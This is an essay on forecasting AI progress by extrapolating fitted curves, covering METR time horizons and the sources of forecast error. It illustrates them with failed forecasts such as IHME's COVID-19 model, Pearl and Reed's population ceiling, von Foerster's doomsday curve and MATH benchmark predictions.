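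No one has a comparable argument for a specific ceiling on time horizons. Some known mechanisms would slow the trend, and others would speed it up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expects slower growth in computing power to slow it, and expects training for agentic work, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed it up. Todd describes a common argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which is that a model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish tasks lasting several weeks may need few new skills for tasks lasting several months.

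The definition of the horizon affects this argument. People also fail more often on long tasks. METR calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for its human contractors, using the same method as for AI models, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the rate that people achieve on tasks of the same length. On this measure, horizons have grown much more steeply, and the data give more support to a faster-than-exponential curve. A model that was as reliable as people at every length would have an infinite horizon, so one would expect horizons measured this way to rise sharply as AI approaches human reliability.

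Physical limits mean that no quantity can grow exponentially forever, but that is not a reason to fit a logistic today. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that exponential growth turns into logistic growth when one subtracts a small term from its equation:

A′ = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the level of AI capability and K is the plateau. If K is many orders of magnitude above the current level, the extra term has almost no effect for a long time, and the simpler curve can be accurate over a huge range of capabilities before it fails. A forecaster who is certain that a ceiling exists but has no evidence about its height should use the exponential for the near future and a wide range of possible ceilings for later years.

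## Extending the line and stating its uncertainty

Many trend charts have a shaded 95% confidence band around the fitted line. The band shows how uncertain the average is at each date, assuming the chosen curve is right and the trend continues. It is too narrow for forecasting a future result because it accounts for only one of the five errors in the table.

| Error | Cause | Growth with distance into the future | In the band? |
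|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Single results scatter around the trend | Constant, or growing if surprises persist | No |
| Slope error | The data are few and noisy | In proportion to time | Yes |
| Choice of curve | Several curves fit the past equally well | Slow at first, then fast | No |
| Change in the test | New versions or tasks stretch the scale | A jump at each change | No |
| Change in the cause | Something new drives progress, or an old driver runs out | In proportion to time since the change | No |

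A prediction interval combines uncertainty about the line with the scatter of individual results around it. But the usual formula assumes that each result deviates independently from a fixed line, so it assumes a surprisingly good year has no effect on later years.

### When surprises persist

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, assumed the opposite. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

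y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Nothing pulls the cost back to an earlier line, so each shock shifts every later year. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend from the latest value. After τ years, the variance of the forecast error is:

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the sum of τ future shocks. The second comes from multiplying the error in μ, which has variance σ²/m, by τ. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of time at first, and roughly in proportion to time once τ is well above m.

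Suppose time horizons grew by an average of two doublings a year over six years, and the yearly growth had a standard deviation of half a doubling. The central forecast for three years ahead is six more doublings. The variance is 0.5² × (3 + 9/6) = 1.125, so the standard deviation is 1.06 doublings. With only six changes, the 95% interval is 2.57 standard deviations each way. A straight line through the same seven yearly values would typically give much narrower intervals:

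| 95% interval three years ahead | Doublings | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence band around the line | ±1.2 | 2.3 |
| Prediction interval around the line | ±1.5 | 2.9 |
| Random walk with drift | ±2.7 | 6.6 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the cost histories of 53 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and solar panels. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. When they divided each error by its predicted size, the errors for different technologies and lead times followed nearly the same distribution.

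The simple version underestimated the errors, because one year of fast improvement tended to follow another. The match improved when each year's change included a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the historical errors, the interval in the example widens to a factor of about 10 each way.

The sample is biased toward predictable technologies because it includes only those whose costs had clearly improved. The model also assumes that μ never changes, so even its wide intervals don't account for a change in what drives the trend.

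### The Rosetta Stone forecast

A forecast by Ho and colleagues, who placed 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, shows how these errors build up. They fitted a straight line to models that set a record at release, using data from 2023 onward. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and they extended the line three years, to October 2028.

To express the result in hours, they needed a link between capability C and METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. The formula gives minutes:

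horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The line gives a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has an index score of 2.65, compared with the 137 minutes METR measured. The index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models.

The following results start from GPT-5 and add three years of growth. The first and last slopes come from a separate fit, described below, that allows the pace to change.

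| Slope (units a year) | Capability in October 2028 | Horizon (hours) | 40-hour weeks | 168-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | 3.71 | 150 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 33 | 7.9 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 125 | 30 |
| 0.689 | 4.72 | 6,200 | 155 | 37 |

Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but do not define a week. The ends of the interval match the table only if a week is 168 hours, which includes nights and weekends. But horizons measure human working time, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* counts a month as 167 working hours. Each of these weeks is therefore about a month of full-time work, so the forecast is for tasks that take a person about 17 months, not the four months that "17 weeks" suggests.

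The central figure also does not match its interval. Seventeen weeks of 168 hours requires a capability of about 4.5, the value in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 4.4, which converts to 11 weeks. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 per year to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, or about eight weeks. The conversion turns small differences in capability into large differences in weeks.

### How small errors multiply

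An error of ΔC in capability multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69ΔC). An error of 0.1 units changes it by 45%, and an error of 0.2, about the spread among the ten best models at the time, doubles it. Epoch AI's summary of the work rounds the yearly gain to 0.6 units, and that rounding alone would lengthen the 2028 horizon by 74%.

An error in the slope, 3.69, matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the data. If the true slope were 5% higher and the 4.58 stayed the same, the horizon at a capability of 4.3 would be 2.2 times as long. In practice, refitting the line would change both numbers, because it still has to pass through the middle of the data. If the line pivots at a capability of 2, the same 5% increase makes the horizon 1.5 times as long.

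The table combines four errors in the 2028 forecast. The first two come from Ho and colleagues' results, including a check in which they refitted the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The other two are illustrative assumptions.

| Source of error | Standard error | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the trend | 0.056 units a year | 1.9 times |
| Which benchmarks are in the index | 0.054 units a year | 1.8 times |
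| Capability at the start | 0.1 units | 1.4 times |
| The 3.69 in the conversion | 5%, pivoting at 2 | 1.5 times |

If these errors are independent, the 95% range is a factor of about 7.5 each way, or 180 to 9,900 hours (a month to five years of full-time work). The first two errors probably overlap, which makes the range too wide, but the range also leaves out future noise and any error in the choice of curve.

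The same uncertainty looks much smaller when expressed as a date. At 0.55 units a year, horizons grow 7.6-fold annually, so a factor of 7.5 in the horizon shifts the date when the line reaches it by only about a year. A forecaster should report the uncertainty both ways, since readers who see only the date may not realize how uncertain the forecast is about what AI will be able to do in a particular month.

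### Testing forecasts on past data

Ho and colleagues also backtested the line by fitting it to data up to September 2024 and comparing its forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the earlier data did not show how much reasoning would help. The team deliberately chose a cutoff close to the worst case, so the size of this error is not typical.

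The start date also affects the forecast. When the team included the sparse data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. The backtest error grew. Predicted capability for 2028 fell from 4.5 to 3.8, which converts to a 13-fold shorter horizon.

The first year of the real forecast has passed. A slope of 0.55 gives a horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, with a range of 18 to 44 hours based on the interval for the slope. METR's latest figure for recent models, about a working week, is above the central forecast but within that range.

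Other backtests suggest that average scores across tasks are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, extrapolated scores to models with ten times the training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. The method they chose uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then uses that rating to predict benchmark scores. It forecast that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified by the start of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because the method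 ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecast turned out to be slightly too high, since Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

A backtest on many models can still contain few independent tests of the trend. If all 38 models come from a period with the same drivers of progress, the backtest measures noise and slope error well but provides almost no information about what happens when those drivers change.

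### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by fitting two straight lines and estimating from the data where they meet. The best fit had a break around April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration. The break also comes several months before the first reasoning models, so either its date is imprecise or something else contributed.

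A forecaster who accepts the break should extend the second line. Its slope of 0.689 is outside the single line's 95% interval, which measures how well the data determine the slope if there is only one.

To test how quickly their method could detect a future acceleration, the team simulated AI models with known capabilities that rose steadily and then faster. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

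The method also raised alarms when nothing had changed, at a rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). That would raise a 10% chance of acceleration to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

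Even when a trend has clearly accelerated, how long the acceleration will last is uncertain and depends on its cause. In November 2026, METR assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

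Three online commentators have suggested other readings of the 2026 data:

- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches it well. After a year, that line would be about four months of old-pace progress behind one with twice the old slope.
- In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about twofold, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. The industry's record line followed whichever company was ahead. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from training models to reason, arriving later.
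- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, discusses a similar bend in OpenAI's pretraining results. OpenAI may have solved problems that had delayed larger training runs, then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

The faster pace could continue or increase if AI is speeding up research, but if a company is catching up after a delay, the pace could fall back once it has caught up. A forecaster can't tell which explanation is right from the slope alone, so they should publish a line for each and give each a probability.

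### From the test to real work

Applying a time horizon to a company's everyday work also requires an estimate of the gap between tests and that work, which Naam tried to measure. He compares inferred and internal 80% horizons for the same models and gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. These larger ratios partly reflect differences between models, so the matched ratios are better evidence about the gap between tests and work.

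Naam finds that the gap between horizons on the test and at work is growing. If it stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would follow the test by about 18 months, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons at work doubled every seven months instead, the gap would triple each year, and a forecast that assumed a fixed 18-month delay would be much too optimistic.

Naam lists three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the index may not be the ideal measure. The conversion is certainly fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the current scale, but Ho and colleagues give two values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one for each version. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 converts to a 50% horizon of about 60 or 125 hours, depending on which value the forecaster uses to match the scales. Both may be too long, given METR's figure of a working week for recent models.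 Even if the inferred horizons were three times too long, a gap of more than tenfold would remain.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, but it matters less for the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's models with their own work. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

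The third objection concerns impossible tasks. Some real assignments may have missing information or no solution, so AI would fail at them however short they were. If a share q of tasks is impossible, the success rate becomes:

p = (1 − q)/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the horizon for possible tasks and β is the steepness of METR's curve. With β = 0.6, making 15% of tasks impossible divides the 80% horizon by 10 but the 50% horizon by only 1.8. If 20% or more of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap.

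It is less likely to explain the gap at 50% success. Naam's OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report on OpenAI's findings, says that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. This suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours, at least 13 times shorter than a working week. The comparison assumes that the agents were about as capable as the models METR tested.

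Differences in how people measure task length may account for much of the rest. METR times people who are new to a project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's times are for its own experienced researchers, a task it counts as 12 minutes could count as 1 to 3.6 hours in METR's suite. The mix of tasks also changes. OpenAI's earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If that work was harder but didn't take people more time, progress would look slower than it was.

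A single conversion factor also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The factor depends, too, on whether success includes tasks that needed human intervention, as more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks did in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

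Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that METR's chart does not forecast unsupervised work, but weak evidence for any particular ratio. It also fits METR's expectation that horizons will vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### What a forecast should report

Costa's five questions about a dated forecast cover the target, the overlap between data on the predictor and the outcome, the links between test versions, the testing conditions and results that share a source. A forecaster should answer these and then state the forecast so that others can check it. For the Rosetta Stone forecast, that could look like this:

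| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and date | The longest 50% time horizon on METR's kind of software tasks, October 2028 |
| Data | Record-setting models from 2023 to late 2025, on 38 benchmarks |
| Central estimate, with the unit defined | 1,330 hours of human work, or 33 weeks of 40 hours |
| Range, with the errors it includes | 180 to 9,900 hours, including errors in the slope, benchmarks, starting level and conversion |
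| Errors outside the range | Future noise, other curves, new versions of METR's test and new causes of progress |
| Results from other slopes | 150 hours at the slope before the 2024 break, 6,200 hours at the slope after it |
| Backtest | Slightly too low from September 2024 |
| Early checkpoint | About 27 hours in November 2026 |
| Link to real work | Unknown; matched 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google were 33 and 41 times shorter |

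The range should come with a probability so that people can score it later. Cotra, for example, gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 for the end of 2026. If her percentiles are well calibrated, about three in five such ranges should contain the result. One outcome isn't enough to check her calibration, but a forecaster who publishes ranges for several dates and measures will soon have enough.

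## Forecasts from fitted curves that failed

Forecasters rarely check how accurate their own forecasts were, so most of the best-documented failures are forecasts that outsiders checked because a lot depended on them. The fullest record is for the COVID-19 model that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released in March 2020. Hospitals used it to plan for beds and staff, and it came up at White House press conferences.

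### How IHME turned many death curves into one forecast

Most epidemic models at the time simulated how infection spreads. IHME's modellers argued that such models overestimate deaths if they ignore how people and governments react, and that case counts depended too heavily on how much each place tested. They decided to fit a curve to reported deaths instead, in four steps:

1. They took 27 US states and 44 states or provinces in other countries where deaths had passed 0.31 per million people.
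2. They set day zero in each place to the day it crossed that threshold, so that early and late epidemics lined up.
3. They adjusted the death rates for differences in age.
4. They fitted one S-shaped curve to every place, with parameters that could vary around shared values.

The curve for the cumulative death rate was:

D(t) = (p/2)·(1 + erf(α(t − β)))

Here t is the number of days since day zero, p is the final death rate, β is the day deaths peak, α sets the steepness, and erf is the Gaussian error function. Other S-shaped curves fitted the data less well.

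Early epidemic data provide little information about p or β, for the same reason that early data cannot reveal a ceiling. IHME estimated them partly from how quickly each place had closed schools and businesses, restricted travel and told people to stay at home. But only Wuhan had been through a whole epidemic wave, so the estimated effect of these measures on the curve was based largely on one city. The forecast also assumed that every state would adopt the remaining measures within a week and keep them in place.

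The choice of curve had another consequence. Daily deaths are the slope of D, which is a symmetric bell curve, and their growth rate is:

−2α²(t − β)

The growth rate of daily deaths on the fitted curve falls by the same amount every day. After the peak, deaths therefore drop at an ever faster rate, whatever people do. In a real epidemic, the rate of decline depends on how much contact people have, and it can stay slow for months.

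### What happened to the forecast

| | Forecast in March 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Over 2,300 deaths a day by the second week of April | About 2,200 a day in the second half of April |
| Fewer than 10 deaths a day | Between 31 May and 6 June | Still over 700 a day in early June |
| Total over four months | 81,114 (95% interval 38,242 to 162,106) | About 150,000 |

The forecast of the peak was very good for its time, but the forecast of the decline failed. A single bell curve that falls from 2,300 deaths a day to 10 in 50 days halves in the first 18 days and again in the next seven. Reported deaths took more than a month to fall by half.

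The four-month total fell inside the interval, but later versions did worse. In early April, IHME cut its central estimate to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with an upper limit of about 127,000. The country passed 60,000 before the end of April and had about 157,000 by early August. The forecast got worse with more data because each update fitted the same symmetric curve to a peak that seemed to be arriving early.

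### Testing the intervals

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) treated the model as a black box and checked how often each state's daily deaths fell inside the 95% interval published the day before.

| Version | Date | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Initial | 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Initial | 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
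| Initial | 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Revised | Six dates, 4–29 April | 74–100% | 0–24% | 0–6% |
| Major revision | 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

For the initial version, between 51% and 76% of states fell outside intervals that should have missed 5%. (The paper's discussion gives 49–73%, but its table supports the higher range.)

The forecasts were for the next day, so a bad curve can't explain all of these misses. The direction of the misses also flipped overnight. 30 March was a Monday, and many health departments report fewer deaths after a weekend and catch up on Tuesday. In describing its method, IHME listed two sources of uncertainty, the estimated parameters and the differences between places, but did not mention the scatter of daily counts around the curve. If IHME left this scatter out, the ranges it published were closer to confidence bands than to prediction intervals.

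An extra day of data also hardly improved the model's forecasts in the 25 places where deaths on 31 March were above the interval. The errors of the one-day and two-day forecasts for those places were almost perfectly correlated (R² of 96%).

*A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) found similar results at longer lead times. In New York State, actual values fell outside the 95% intervals for 45.7% of forecasts made from 24 to 31 March for up to 14 days ahead. Marchant's team had found the model's one-day forecasts consistently accurate in New York, though much less so in neighboring New Jersey. Together, the New York results suggest that one-day accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy over the following two weeks.

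The New York study also tested three rival models. Two missed the intended coverage too. The third, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, came fairly close, but its predictions began only in mid-April. At most 30% of each model's daily predictions were within 10% of the reported deaths, with two exceptions. IHME was one exception, but only when the researchers scored it against one of the available death counts. Forecasting daily deaths in spring 2020 was hard for everyone, and IHME's errors stand out partly because so many people relied on the model.

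### The criticism and the change of method

Epidemiologists criticized the model within weeks. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that it did not model transmission and that there was no epidemiological reason for deaths to follow the assumed curve. They also doubted that American restrictions would have the same effect as Wuhan's.

In its first paper, IHME named its reliance on one completed epidemic as the main limitation and promised frequent updates, but also called its intervals "appropriately large". According to *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020), the modellers acknowledged the poor coverage and widened the intervals until they contained more than 95% of outcomes.

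Widening the prediction intervals fixed their coverage, but Marchant and colleagues found that the April versions' central predictions were no more accurate than the first version's, and possibly less accurate. They questioned whether intervals that wide were still useful for allocating ventilators.

The county-level study based its prediction intervals on recent forecast errors. It took the largest percentage error in a county's forecasts over the previous five days and extended the next interval by that percentage above and below the forecast. If the size of the errors has no trend, the next error has a one-in-six chance of being larger than all of the last five, so the interval should cover about 83% of outcomes. This method doesn't require a theory of where errors come from, but it does require frequent outcomes, which a forecaster of yearly AI progress does not have.

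In early May, IHME combined its curve with a simulation of transmission, and its forecast for early August rose from about 72,000 deaths to about 134,000. That was much closer to the outcome, but short-term coverage was poor again, this time because the model predicted too many deaths. Three days after the release, deaths were within the forecast interval in only 23% of states. IHME later moved to a full transmission model, which the IHME COVID-19 Forecasting Team and Hay describe in *COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*. It tracks people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, so, unlike the bell curve, it allows deaths to decline slowly, or to rise again if people have more contact.

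IHME's alignment on day zero was reasonable, but several later steps in building its pooled trend line failed. IHME took the end of the curve from a single city, chose a shape that forced a fast decline, and published intervals that were too narrow. A next-day check could have revealed only the narrow intervals.

### A false ceiling

In 1920, the biologists Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the United States population counts from the censuses of 1790 to 1910 in their paper *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States since 1790 and Its Mathematical Representation*. The data came from one source, but the country's land area more than tripled over the period, so the censuses did not all cover the same territory.

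Pearl and Reed first tried a formula without a ceiling and rejected it as a general law because no population can grow forever. They then chose a logistic that passed through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. In millions, with t as the calendar year, it was approximately:

population = 197.3/(1 + e^(−0.0313(t − 1914.3)))

Pearl and Reed's curve put the ceiling on the US population at 197 million. They expected readers to find this too low, and defended it with a calculation suggesting that a population that large would have to import much of its food.

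The table compares the curve with later censuses of the same territory, which excludes Alaska and Hawaii.

| Year | Curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +2% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | 0% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +4% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 | −1% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 178.5 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 202.2 | −17% |

The curve was an excellent forecast of the US population for 30 years. In 1950, four decades after the last census used in the fit, its error was about 1%. That accuracy was partly luck, because growth fell below the curve in the 1930s and then rebounded. The baby boom pushed the population well above the curve, and in the late 1960s the population passed the curve's supposed maximum. The 2020 census counted 331 million people in all 50 states.

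The ceiling was based only on a slowdown in average growth, from 3.0% a year before 1850 to 2.3% after it, and on the logistic's assumption that growth slows in proportion to population until it reaches zero. Repeating the calculation with the censuses of 1850, 1910 and 1970 gives a ceiling of about 277 million, which the population had also passed by 2000. Both fits follow the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues describe, with a midpoint close to the present and, in the first case, a ceiling not far from twice the current level. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons failed in the same way, but within months.

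### A false explosion

Forty years after Pearl and Reed, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the opposite mistake in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960). They combined about two dozen estimates of world population, from different sources, that went back roughly 2,000 years. The curve was a hyperbola:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fitted curve's denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, making the predicted population infinite. The standard error on the date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster's paper was partly a provocation, and the date was also his birthday, but it proposed a serious mechanism in which larger populations cooperate and invent more, and so grow faster.

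| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | About 1% |

When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the hyperbola required it to keep rising. Yet the population was still above the curve as late as 1990, so someone comparing only totals could have concluded that doomsday would come early. A population total reflects centuries of growth, so it responds slowly when the growth rate changes. The same is true of any cumulative measure, including IHME's cumulative deaths, so it makes sense to check a trend's growth rate as well as its level.

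Both population forecasts made growth depend on population size alone. In Pearl and Reed's formula, each additional million people lowers the growth rate by about 0.016 percentage points. In von Foerster and colleagues' formula, each additional billion raises it by about half a percentage point. Both formulas fit their own data well, but neither included contraception, the cost of raising children or changes in immigration law, and fitting the old data more closely would not have added these factors.

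### The MATH benchmark

The best-known forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about MATH, a 2021 set of competition problems. One came from a fitted curve and another from human judgment.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark and tested four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on it. The models, which had about 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored between 5.4% and 6.9%. The paper extended a straight line through those scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. It concluded that progress would probably require new methods instead of larger models.

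The judgment came from a forecasting contest that Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, commissioned that summer and reviewed in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google published results for Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 50.3%.

A straight line through raw percentages is a poor choice for scores near zero, but the unit doesn't explain the failure, because refitting the four GPT-2 scores in logits still gives about 10^19 parameters for a score of 40%. For a model of Minerva's size, the two lines predict 10% and 12%. PaLM, the model Google used to build Minerva, scored 8.8%, so the line was roughly right about the effect of size alone.

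The rest of the improvement came from changes other than size. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its reasoning. That raised the score to about 34% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 50.3%. The contest's forecast was the one that failed, because its question covered any method. The best published score had been 6.9% until that week, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too high on almost any earlier day.

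### Cotra's time horizon

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year combined a curve with an adjustment, so the error from each can be separated. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of just under five hours, and her median forecast was 24 hours. The table extrapolates from the same starting point, from the model's release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026, using the doubling times that ryan_greenblatt published in August 2025.

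| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average | 18 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 22 hours |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 38 hours |

By November the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal's report on METR's update. An exponential fitted to the most recent data would have been close. The long-run exponential was too low by about one doubling, and Cotra's adjustment closed only about a third of that gap. The error came from the choice of years to fit, not from the type of curve.

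In January, the faster rate rested on a few models, and people who expected a sharp acceleration had recently been wrong. ryan_greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting progress fast enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". She considered the 12-hour estimate noisy and based her view on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

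That revision may turn out to be too high. METR's November figure of a working week is about 40 hours, the top of her original 20th-to-80th percentile range. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. The November figure depends on estimated times for METR's longest tasks, so 100 hours is still possible. But if the horizon ends the year near 50 hours, the January median will have been too low and the March one too high, each by a factor of two.

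Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, simply by extending the trend line. The record score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. The record is now 174. Epoch AI refits the scale as results arrive, so the comparison is approximate, but progress has been roughly a third faster than the trend.

### Todd's record and FrontierMath

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

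| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd, 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track |
| Most forecasters, 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
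| AI researchers, solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Like Cotra, he wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. He also had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

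Those two steps are 0.71 and 0.81 in logits, which supports his point. Logits also show how much a better unit could have helped, and where it could not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives FrontierMath scores of 2% when forecasters made their predictions for 2025, 24% shortly afterwards, once OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The table extends lines from those scores to September 2026.

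| Starting score in December 2024 | Line through percentages | Line through logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

One combination comes within three points of the actual 94% and is easy to identify in hindsight. A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have had to choose the unit and decide whether to count a jump that happened within weeks of the starting date. The decision about the jump made more difference. Neither choice would have produced a forecast as low as 32%, but Todd made his forecast in August 2025, before the year-end score existed.

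The researchers' estimate of 2054 is a different kind of error. No one had a series of scores leading up to a famous unsolved problem, so the survey's respondents had no curve to extend and had to guess how far current systems were from solving one. Todd himself guessed a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and new discoveries.

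### Forecasts that were too high

Doubling every AI forecast because of these cases would have made many others less accurate. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also forecast $17 billion in AI revenue for that year, but the reported figure was $30.5 billion. In Steinhardt's contest, MATH scores far exceeded the forecast, but image classifiers scored 67% on a test of whether they can withstand deliberate tampering, slightly below the forecast of 70%.

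Extending a curve can also give a forecast that is far too high. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, but growth over the following years was much slower.

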